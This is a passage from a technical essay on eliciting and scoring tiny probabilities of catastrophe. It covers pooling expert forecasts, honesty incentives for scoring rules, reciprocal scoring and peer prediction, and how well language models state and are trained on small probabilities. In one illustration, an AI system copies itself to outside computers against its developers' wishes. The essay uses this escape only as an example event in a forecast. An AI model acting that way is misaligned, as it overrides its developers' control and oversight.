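| 1.5 | Average $1/\sqrt p$, then convert back | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean: average $1/p$, then convert back | 1 in 337,000 |

The rules that punish understatement most are paired with the lowest pooled forecasts. This seems backwards, but it happens because the guarantee only compares the pool's score with the experts' average score. At $\alpha=2$, the expert who said 1 in 1,000,000 scores so badly if the catastrophe happens that a very low pooled forecast can still beat the average. An official who chose the Itakura–Saito loss for fear of underestimating the risk, and then used the matching pool, would get the lowest estimate in the table.

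The official therefore can't use Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem to work out which number is closest to the truth. That depends on why the experts disagree. If each believes a different theory and the official thinks the theories are equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct. If they all have roughly the same view, but each is off by some random factor when turning it into a number, the geometric mean cancels much of the error. The XPT's public survey suggests that such factors can be enormous, which favours the geometric mean for careless or inexperienced respondents. The survey is weaker evidence about experts who have worked out their numbers in detail.

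A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean of all the forecasts zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which pools the XPT's forecasts in several ways, leaves the zeros out, but this removes the most optimistic people and raises the result. Even among the remaining forecasters, one in twenty put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 80 million or less. A better remedy than dropping zeros is to ask anyone who answers zero whether they mean 1 in a million, 1 in a billion or truly impossible.

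Some organisers also adjust the pooled number. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that people avoid probabilities close to 0 and 1, which keeps averaged forecasts away from those extremes too. A common correction raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes forecasts away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 30% becomes 22%, a modest change that organisers can check against past results. The same power turns 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 1,000,000, and the official has no record of past catastrophes to check that change against.

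## Can experts be paid for honesty about an event that may never resolve?

A payment that depends on whether the catastrophe happens gives experts almost no reason to be honest about a tiny probability, and no reason at all if the catastrophe would kill them. The official with the prevention budget can instead pay experts for predicting one another's answers. Those payments can be large and prompt, but they reward experts for knowing what the group thinks, even if the group is wrong.

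### The most a payment can do

Suppose the official uses a proper scoring rule that pays each expert between 0 and $B$ dollars, depending on the report and the outcome. An expert who reports $q$ receives $R(q,1)$ if the catastrophe happens and $R(q,0)$ if it doesn't. Higher values of $R$ are better for the expert.

Take an expert who believes $p$ but reports $q$. Let $a=R(p,1)-R(q,1)$ and $b=R(p,0)-R(q,0)$ be the amounts the expert gives up in the two cases. The expected cost of the false report is $pa+(1-p)b$. But the rule also has to keep a second person honest, one who believes $q$ and might be tempted to report $p$. That person must not gain by switching, so $qa+(1-q)b\le 0$, which means that $b\le -qa/(1-q)$. Putting this into the first expert's cost gives

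$$pa+(1-p)b\;\le\;\frac{a\,(p-q)}{1-q}\;\le\;\frac{B\,|p-q|}{1-q},$$

because $a$ can't be larger than $B$ in either direction.

The limit holds for every proper rule, including the tail-weighted ones. With $B$ at 1,000 dollars, it comes to:

| Belief | Report | Most the false report can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10.10 dollars |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 cents |
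| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.1 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.9 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.00 dollars |

The official can reach the limit in the second row with a simple rule that offers a choice between 1,000 dollars if the catastrophe happens and ten cents if it doesn't. Someone who believes 1 in 1,000,000 and picks the 1,000 dollars gives up almost ten cents for a bet worth a tenth of a cent. But this rule only separates beliefs above 1 in 10,000 from beliefs below it, so it does nothing to discourage that person from reporting 1 in 20,000. To make the mistake in the second row cost 100 dollars, the official would have to put about a million dollars at stake for each expert.

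Experts may still answer honestly, since most people probably prefer to tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. But a ten-cent incentive is too small to counteract haste, embarrassment or politics.

### When the money is worth less after the catastrophe

Scoring rules assume that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens. That is reasonable for rain, but after a catastrophe the expert may be dead, an official's department may no longer exist, or money may buy very little. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that the probabilities experts state can depend on what else they stand to gain or lose from the event, as well as on the payments for their answers.

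Let a dollar be worth $k$ times as much to the expert if the catastrophe happens as it is otherwise. The expert then chooses $q$ to maximise

$$k\,p\,R(q,1)+(1-p)\,R(q,0).$$

Dividing by $kp+1-p$, which doesn't depend on the report, turns this into the expected payment of someone who believes

$$p'=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}.$$

A proper rule makes that person report $p'$, so our expert does best by reporting $p'$ too. This multiplies the reported odds by $k$, and when the probability is small, it multiplies the reported probability by about $k$ as well.

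Suppose two experts both believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. One expects a 10% chance of surviving the catastrophe and getting paid, so $k$ is 0.1 and the best report is about 1 in 10,000. The other expects to survive but lose most of their savings, which would make each remaining dollar ten times as valuable, so $k$ is 10 and the best report is about 1 in 100. Their reports differ by a factor of 100 even though their beliefs are the same. An official who knew each expert's $k$ could correct the distortion, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn $k$.

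If the catastrophe is human extinction, $k$ is 0. Only the payment made if humanity survives counts, and every strictly proper rule makes that payment largest for an expert who reported a 0% chance of extinction. So an expert who cares only about the payment reports 0%, even if they believe extinction is 90% likely.

Small payments reduce the effect of risk aversion, but they don't solve this problem, because $k$ is the same whether the expert gets ten dollars or 1,000.

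Paying experts in advance can help, because they can spend the money before any catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan gave Yudkowsky 100 dollars immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, the terms favour Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of AI ending the world by then is above 50%.

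When the probability of extinction is small, the fair repayment on a loan depends much more on interest than on the expert's belief. Suppose an expert borrows 1,000 dollars for ten years at 4% and has to repay it only if there is no extinction. The fair repayment is about 1,480 dollars for someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 1,000,000 and about 1,495 dollars for someone who puts it at 1 in 100. Changing the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point moves the repayment by about as much as switching between these two beliefs.

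### When experts want to influence policy

An expert may also care about what the official does with the answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Someone whose company sells AI may have reasons to state a low number.

Even a small interest in swaying the official can overwhelm a score. Suppose an expert believes the probability is 1 in 1,000,000 and values each tenfold increase in the official's estimate at one dollar. If the official pays by the Brier score at 1,000 dollars a point, the expert does best by reporting about 1.5%. Under the log score at the same rate, the best report is about 1 in 2,300, which is closer but still more than 400 times too high.

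An expert who wants to lower the estimate has no reason to stop lowering their reported probability, as long as it stays above zero. Each further tenfold reduction costs them at most a quarter of a cent in expected log score and gains them another dollar's worth of influence.

Paying more would help in principle, but the official can't pay enough to sway someone who thinks the future of humanity depends on the number. It may work better to keep answers unpublished or anonymous, or to ask people with less at stake.

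### Paying in lottery tickets

Risk aversion is the only distortion with a neat theoretical solution. The official uses the score to set the expert's chance of winning a fixed prize, instead of paying money for a good score. Because the expert can only win or not win, one who follows standard expected utility theory wants the highest chance of winning, however cautious they are about money.

The best-known version is the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013. An expert who reports $q$ wins the prize with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. The overall chance of winning is therefore one minus the expected Brier score. To run it, the organiser draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. The expert wins if the event happens and $q$ is above the smaller number, or if the event doesn't happen and $q$ is below the larger one.

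Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this makes people honest. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 2 in 10, and then asked them for that chance. The right answer was the number the students had just read, and they could win an eight-dollar prize. Each student did this ten times, with chances between 20% and 80%.

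All the students heard that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. What varied between groups of about 60 was how much else they learned about the incentives:

| What students learned | False answers |
|---|---|
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% |
| Also how the random draw works, in words | 24.5% |
| The chances of winning for each possible answer | 41.5% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

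Students who could see the incentives gave nearly twice as many false answers as those who knew only that honesty was best. False answers were off by 17 percentage points on average. When the right answer wasn't 50%, about 54% of the informed students' false answers erred towards 50% and 33% towards the nearer extreme. The less informed students' false answers didn't lean towards 50%. Only 15% of the informed students gave the right answer all ten times, compared with 50% of the less informed. In a further group, students started without the details and learned their chances of winning after each round. The share of their answers that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

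Risk aversion, measured at the end of the session, didn't predict who gave false answers. The students seem to have been hedging. If a student is 80% sure the urn is red, answering 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. This reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, though it looks like a good trade. Several students said they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. When Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs and let people choose directly among the pairs of chances, most still didn't choose the best one.

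The misreporting was also large enough to change a research finding. In a repeat of a well-known experiment on competition, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women of winning when participants didn't see the details of the incentives. When participants saw the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

Ordinary Brier-type payments have the same problem as lottery tickets. Explaining their incentives raised the share of false answers from 25.6% to 39.2%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

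Students in the 2022 experiments never had to repeat back a chance below 20%, but the temptation to hedge is probably greater near zero. An expert who believes 1 in 1,000,000 and reports it has a 0.0002% chance of the prize if the catastrophe happens. Reporting 1% raises that to 2%, and if the catastrophe doesn't happen, it lowers the chance of winning only from almost 100% to 99.99%. Someone who hedges would report the 1%, and the official would get an answer 10,000 times higher than the expert believes.

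One response is to tell participants that honesty is their best strategy without giving them the numbers. Of the 60 students who were told only this, one asked for the details afterwards. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about experiments that ask participants to trust incentives they can't see, though a version that described the incentives in words did about as well. Withholding the numbers may not work on AI researchers and superforecasters, many of whom know exactly how scoring rules behave. Paying in lottery tickets also leaves the other problems in place, since a dead person can't use a prize any more than cash.

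### Paying experts to predict each other

The official can avoid waiting for the catastrophe by rewarding something that will soon be known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which the organiser divides accurate forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is.

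If the other group is trying to find the truth, a forecaster's best prediction of its answer should be their own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on when they can't communicate.

For tiny probabilities, this has an advantage over any scoring of the catastrophe itself, because the other group's median will certainly exist and the reward isn't multiplied by one in a million. Suppose the official pays 1,000 dollars minus 100 dollars times the square of the number of factors of ten between the prediction and the median. Someone who predicts 1 in 10,000 when the median is 1 in 1,000,000 loses 400 dollars for certain, whereas the limit on ordinary payments was ten cents. The rule has to use logarithms, as counting factors of ten does, because the squared distance between the plain probabilities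 would cost the same person about a thousandth of a cent. The official can also pay the experts before any catastrophe happens.

But people can also converge on answers other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Agreement on any of the three answers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. If Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

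A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't may also score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. If each has a 1% chance, however, the whole team misses the article 61% of the time, and the forecaster would score better by ignoring it. They also suggest anonymous membership or more than two teams to guard against friends coordinating across teams.

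### Does reciprocal scoring produce accurate forecasts?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes, another for prizes based on how well they matched a panel of superforecasters, and the third for prizes awarded at random. Errors are on a scale where the third group's mean is 0 and lower is better:

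| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome scoring on people's best guesses. The last column slightly favours outcome scoring but is hard to interpret. It sums the squared distances from the outcome to each person's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, so it rewards people for putting all five at the same value.

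The more serious limitation is that the panel of superforecasters was competing for prizes based on the outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting forecasters who had a strong incentive to be accurate. With a question about extinction, both groups would be predicting other people's forecasts, and neither group's rewards would depend on the outcome.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid deaths, with and without 13 policies such as mask mandates. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check most of those estimates, but the forecasts without new policies can be compared with actual deaths, and they were too low. The median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about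 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

So two independent teams agreed, and both their estimates were far too low. Forecasters scored only on outcomes might have made the same mistake, since the pandemic surprised many people, but the case shows that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Of the 19 forecasters who later completed a questionnaire, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%, which would hardly matter for a tiny probability.

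### Published medians and the XPT

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, so the answer that earned most depended on whose forecasts people had to predict. An expert who privately puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, and knows that superforecasters tend to say 0.38%, earns most by predicting 0.38% if the superforecasters are the target. The tournament could ask people separately for their own beliefs, but paying them to predict others gives them no incentive to report those beliefs honestly. The people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so even their predictions of others partly reflected their own views.

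Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the XPT's medians are now public, so a forecaster in any later tournament who wants to match others can start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. The forecasts might then converge without anyone having learned anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to find.

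The model in the 2021 paper makes it possible to calculate how strong the pull of a published number could be. In that model, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the average forecast, and everyone reports honestly. But the model assumes that people start with no shared information. Now add a published number. Let $w$ be the weight a sensible person would give to their own evidence, with the rest on the published number, and let $r$ be the share of their motivation that comes from matching others. If everybody gives their own evidence weight $a$ in their reports, each person expects theirs to carry weight $aw$ in the average, so the best report satisfies $a=(1-r)w+r\,aw$, or

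$$a=\frac{(1-r)\,w}{1-rw}.$$

With no published number, $w$ and $a$ are both 1, which is the original result. If people care only about the prize, $r$ is 1 and $a$ is 0, so everyone repeats the published number.

A forecaster whose own evidence points to 1 in 100,000, and who trusts it as much as the published 0.38%, should believe the probability is about 1 in 5,100, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If matching others makes up 90% of the motivation, the weight on the forecaster's own evidence drops from 50% to 9%, and the forecaster reports about 1 in 450. An official could reduce this effect by keeping earlier medians secret or by asking about risks with no published estimate, but neither is easy for AI extinction.

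### Truth serum and peer prediction

Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, also needs no outcome. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose the official asks a large group of experts whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000, and asks each of them to predict what share of the group will give each answer. If 30% say "above" but the typical prediction was 20%, everyone who said "above" gets $\ln(0.30/0.20)$, or 0.41 points (higher is better here). Everyone who said "below" gets $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

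This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who thinks the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than other people predict, and so to earn the bonus. The errors of the most worried XPT participants fit this pattern. But the proof also assumes a large group whose members start from the same prior and draw the same conclusions from holding the same opinion. That is hard to believe of people who still disagreed after months of discussion. Published surveys also weaken the incentive. If everyone already knows that 30% will say "above", no answer is more common than expected, and the bonus is zero whatever anyone answers.

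A related method, choice-matching, links each person's payment to the predictions made by others who chose the same answer. Lying about their opinion would therefore tie their payment to people whose predictions they expect to be worse. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that truth serum made people answer online surveys more honestly, although those surveys weren't about one-in-a-million risks.

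In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described in 2005, the organiser turns one person's answer into a forecast of another's. Suppose two experts inspect the same AI system, and each finds it either worrying or reassuring. A worried expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the other is worried too, while a reassured expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is worried. If the first expert answers "worrying", the organiser records a 70% forecast that the second will say the same. If the first answers "reassuring", the organiser records 20% instead. The forecast is then scored against the second expert's answer with the Brier score. If the second expert is honest, the first does best by being honest too.

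However, both experts could do better by not inspecting anything. With these numbers, honest experts get an average score of 0.18, where lower is better. Each would score 0.09 if both always said "worrying", and 0.04 if both always said "reassuring", the behaviour an official would least want to reward. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy that uses many questions and subtracts the agreement between answers to unrelated ones, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. The organiser needs many similar questions, such as inspections of many systems.

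Even when these methods work, they reveal only what experts think. If all the experts overlook the same danger, they can still collect every reward for honest estimates that leave it out.

### Scoring the warning signs

The remaining option is to score experts on events that will resolve soon and are related to the catastrophe. Karger and colleagues recommended this in their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk. They would choose groups of early indicators that are related to the catastrophe but only weakly to each other, and arrange them in trees. One tree starts with whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, continues with economic growth by 2045 and ends with an existential catastrophe by 2070.

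The "evidence ratio" measures how useful an indicator is. The numerator is the gap between forecasters' average probability of catastrophe if the indicator occurs and their average if it doesn't. The denominator is the typical spread of their answers in each case, plus a small constant. An indicator unrelated to the catastrophe, such as whether the Red Sox win the World Series, scores about zero.

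For tiny probabilities, the evidence ratio should be calculated from the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose 19 of 20 forecasters think that an indicator would raise the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, and one forecaster says the risk is 1% with or without the indicator. The ordinary ratio is about 0.004, because the one high forecast accounts for almost all of the spread. The logarithmic ratio is about 1.2. Both versions measure only what forecasters believe about the link between the indicator and the risk, and they could all be wrong.

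Good indicators are also hard to find. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a wider nuclear war, but Karger and colleagues suggest that its probability might be below 1 in 100,000, so a question about it would have the same problems as a question about the catastrophe itself. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely, but they are much weaker evidence about that risk. For AI, making a question precise enough to resolve may also make it less relevant to what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about human–machine "intelligence parity" before 2040, on which the forecast stood at 96% with over 1,300 forecasters. Its resolution depended on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

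Scoring forecasts of indicators doesn't test experts' estimates of how likely those indicators are to lead to catastrophe. Let $A$ be the event that an AI system copies itself to outside computers against its developers' wishes within three years, and $X$ the catastrophe. Both of the official's experts might give $A$ a 20% chance and receive identical scores. If $X$ can't happen without $A$, the expert who puts the overall chance of $X$ at 1 in 100 must think it has a 5% chance once $A$ has happened, while the one who says 1 in 1,000,000 must put that chance at 1 in 200,000, so they disagree only about the chance of $X$ given $A$. The official also can't assume that people who forecast indicators well are right about that chance, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between accuracy on the XPT's early questions and estimates of long-term risk.

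Still, the official can use the indicators to check whether an expert's numbers fit together, without waiting for anything to resolve. The probability of a catastrophe can't be smaller than the probability that $A$ happens and the catastrophe follows, so

$$P(X\mid A)\;\le\;\frac{P(X)}{P(A)}.$$

An expert who puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000 and the chance of $A$ at 20% can't consistently put the risk above 1 in 200,000 after $A$ has happened. If the same expert says such an escape would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk has to be at least 1 in 500, or 2,000 times the original answer.

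## Do language models give accurate tiny probabilities when asked?

Nobody knows yet whether language models' tiny probabilities are accurate. The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but no published study seems to have tested whether the events they put below 1% happen as rarely as forecast. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging, because models tend to answer with a few round numbers, and their probabilities for an event and its parts can be inconsistent by far more than one in a million.

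### Getting a number out of a model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. The official with the prevention budget could use the model in several ways to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state a probability, such as "0.1%". This works with any chatbot, and the answer can be as small as the format allows.

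The official could also ask a yes-or-no question and look up the probability the model computed for the token "yes". This number can be extremely small, but it measures how likely the model is to write "yes", which depends on the question's wording and the model's tendencies as well as on what it has learned about the event.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a hybrid method that asks for a two-digit percentage, then averages over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probability. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of writing "00" and a 0.1% chance of writing "50". Asking it once will almost always give 0%, while the average is 0.05%. That 0.05% comes entirely from the small chance of writing "50", so it isn't evidence that the model carefully estimated a small risk.

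Another approach is to ask the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. This fails for probabilities near zero, even with unlimited repeats, because a model that thinks an event has a 1% chance should answer "no" every time.

Finally, the official can offer the model a choice between bets or actions, as with human experts, and see where it switches from one to the other. A model that declines a precaution worth taking at any risk above 1 in 1,000 is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

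All of these concern events in the world. Computing how often a model itself produces some rare output is a separate problem.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers aren't yet known. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

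Some of this skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench shows the AI systems the current market price, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but an independent check also supports this. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price after correcting for the number of comparisons.

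Copying market prices is a reasonable way to forecast an election, but those prices are nearly useless for a remote catastrophe.

Metaculus runs a stricter contest in which the AI systems can't see the human forecasts. It compares a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The score on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 per question, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of −0.26 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.25% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. The difference between the teams was far from statistically significant, although four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

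None of this shows how well models handle tiny probabilities. Suppose a tenth of the questions on ForecastBench had a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a model answered 1% to all of them. Its average Brier score would worsen by 0.00001. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier comparison, reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017, about 1,700 times as much.

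Some successful bots can't give tiny probabilities because they keep every forecast between a fixed minimum and maximum. Among the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament whose makers answered a survey, 38% did this. A minimum can be sensible. If a bot has a 1% chance of misreading a question, and the event has a 50% chance of happening in those cases, the bot should never report much less than 0.5%, however unlikely the event looks. Ord and colleagues apply the same correction to safety reports that might contain a mistake.

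### What is known about the lowest probabilities

Researchers usually check calibration by sorting forecasts into ten equal bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened. The lowest bin covers forecasts from 0% to 10%. If a model gives a probability of 0.01% for each of a thousand questions and ten of the events happen, it has understated the risk by a factor of 100, but the bin shows an error of only about one percentage point.

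Models would be much easier to test than people because they can answer a million questions, but finding that many suitable questions would be hard. Some could come from templates, such as whether each of several thousand companies' shares will fall by a third tomorrow. But one market crash would settle many of these questions at once, and models might answer them well by relying on published statistics of a kind that doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

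The best evidence that models favour certain numbers comes from a different task, in which they answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models this way on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, with confidence given as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings.

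| Model | Favourite confidence | Share of answers | Correct when it gave that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |

Gemini was wrong on about a fifth of the answers it gave with a confidence of 100, which implies no chance of error. GPT-5.2's confidence of 95 implies a 5% chance of error, but the actual error rate was three times that. Similarly, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 on questions about causes of death were wrong one time in eight.

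Dai and Wang also found that the models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones more cleanly on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The 0 to 20 scale would be useless to the official, because its smallest answer above zero is 5%. Unusual scales, such as 0 to 73, didn't stop the models from favouring round numbers.

In forecasting, by contrast, models have tended to stay too far from 0 and 1. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four 2024 models on 100 questions. With a plain prompt, their forecasts were on average only 13 percentage points from 50%. Today's models forecast much better, but they also seem to avoid very low probabilities for AI risk. In Kauk's survey, only about one in twenty answered below 3.5%, although the prompt instructions were to use as many decimal places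 as needed.

A model may be too ready to rule out its own mistakes but too reluctant to rule out events in the world, so a single adjustment can't correct both errors.

A model's answer also depends on whether the prompt contains a number it can reuse. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that all 16 models it tested repeated the base rate correctly when a scenario stated one. When they had to work out the probability themselves, 14 leaned towards good outcomes and two towards bad ones. An official who wants an independent estimate should therefore leave the human experts' figures out of the prompt, since a model given 1 in 1,000,000 may repeat it.

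Models may be better at ranking events by probability than at estimating the probabilities themselves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine, or about 10%. Still, in a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, there is a 71% chance that the model had given the resolved one the higher probability. If the same is true of disasters, the official might learn something from a model's ranking of them even if all its probabilities are wrong.

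### When an event and its parts disagree

Some errors can be found before any outcome is known. If a model gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe from AI and a 0.5% chance to a catastrophe from any cause, at least one answer must be wrong.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether models' forecasts of share prices contradict one another. The study asked 15 models about overlapping events, each in a separate conversation, and treated the answers as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and it exists only if the odds contradict one another. One model assigned probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. Someone who bet on each range and against the combination would be sure to gain 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

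The largest guaranteed profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the largest change to any single probability. This adjustment averaged 0.2 percentage points for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216.

Even 0.2 percentage points is 2,000 times one in a million. Most of the share-price events were not rare, so the inconsistencies might be smaller near zero. But this measure, like the Brier score, would miss large relative errors there. Suppose a model gives AI extinction a chance of 1 in 1,000 and extinction from any cause a chance of 1 in 1,000,000. The first probability should be no higher than the second, but it is 1,000 times as high. The guaranteed profit is still only 0.05 cents per dollar, a quarter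 of GPT-OSS-120B's average. The official has to compare ratios to find contradictions between tiny probabilities.

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less consistent when the prompt included the company's name or a news headline, and more consistent when it included a count of past returns in each range. Irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

### Training models with scoring rules

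Developers can train a model with a scoring rule by giving it questions with known answers, scoring its probabilities and adjusting it to score better. Strictly proper rules differ greatly in how strongly they push the model towards the honest probability.

Suppose training adjusts a probability $q$ through its log-odds, $z=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, as most classifiers do. When $z$ changes slightly, $q$ changes by $q(1-q)$ times as much. The earlier result for a rule with weight function $\omega$ was that the expected score has slope $(q-p)\,\omega(q)$ with respect to $q$. With respect to $z$, the slope is therefore

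$$(q-p)\,\omega(q)\,q(1-q).$$

The log score's weight is $1/(q(1-q))$, which cancels the factor $q(1-q)$ and leaves a slope of $q-p$. The Brier score's weight is 2, so its slope is $2(q-p)\,q(1-q)$. At $q=0.01$, the extra factor $2q(1-q)$ is 0.0198, so the Brier score's slope is about a fiftieth of the log score's.

The table gives the size of the push when the true chance is 1 in 1,000,000:

| Current probability | Log score | Brier score | Itakura–Saito loss |
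|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 0.99 |

Suppose a model starts by giving a 1% probability to an event that has not happened, and each training step changes the log-odds by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the log-odds. If the event keeps not happening, getting down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 9,900 steps under the log score, 25 million under the Brier score, and five under the Itakura–Saito loss. But if the event then happened once, the Itakura–Saito loss would raise the log-odds by about 10,000 in a single step, which would wreck most training runs.

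Training software often rescales its steps, so the literal counts matter less than how a question compares with others. Under the Brier score, if a model gives 1% to an event with a negligible true chance, the resulting gradient is less than a thousandth as large as it would be for a similar question where the model says 50%. A model trained on both questions will mostly learn from the one at 50%.

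Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot that writes its probability as text by having it write several answers and making the better-scoring ones more likely. If the event doesn't happen, writing 0.01% instead of 1% improves the Brier score by about 0.0001 and the log score by about 0.01, so the Brier score again rewards the lower answer about a hundredth as much.

### Brier rewards and log rewards in practice

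Two methods from 2025 train models to state their confidence in their answers. RLCR, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. Rewarding Doubt, by Paul Stangel and colleagues, uses the log score and clips the confidence so that the penalty can't become infinite.

The choice matters for more than calibration when a single reward covers both the answer and the confidence. Suppose an answer has chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ honestly. With the Brier score, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so a better answer always earns more. If one replaces the Brier score with the log score, it becomes

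$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

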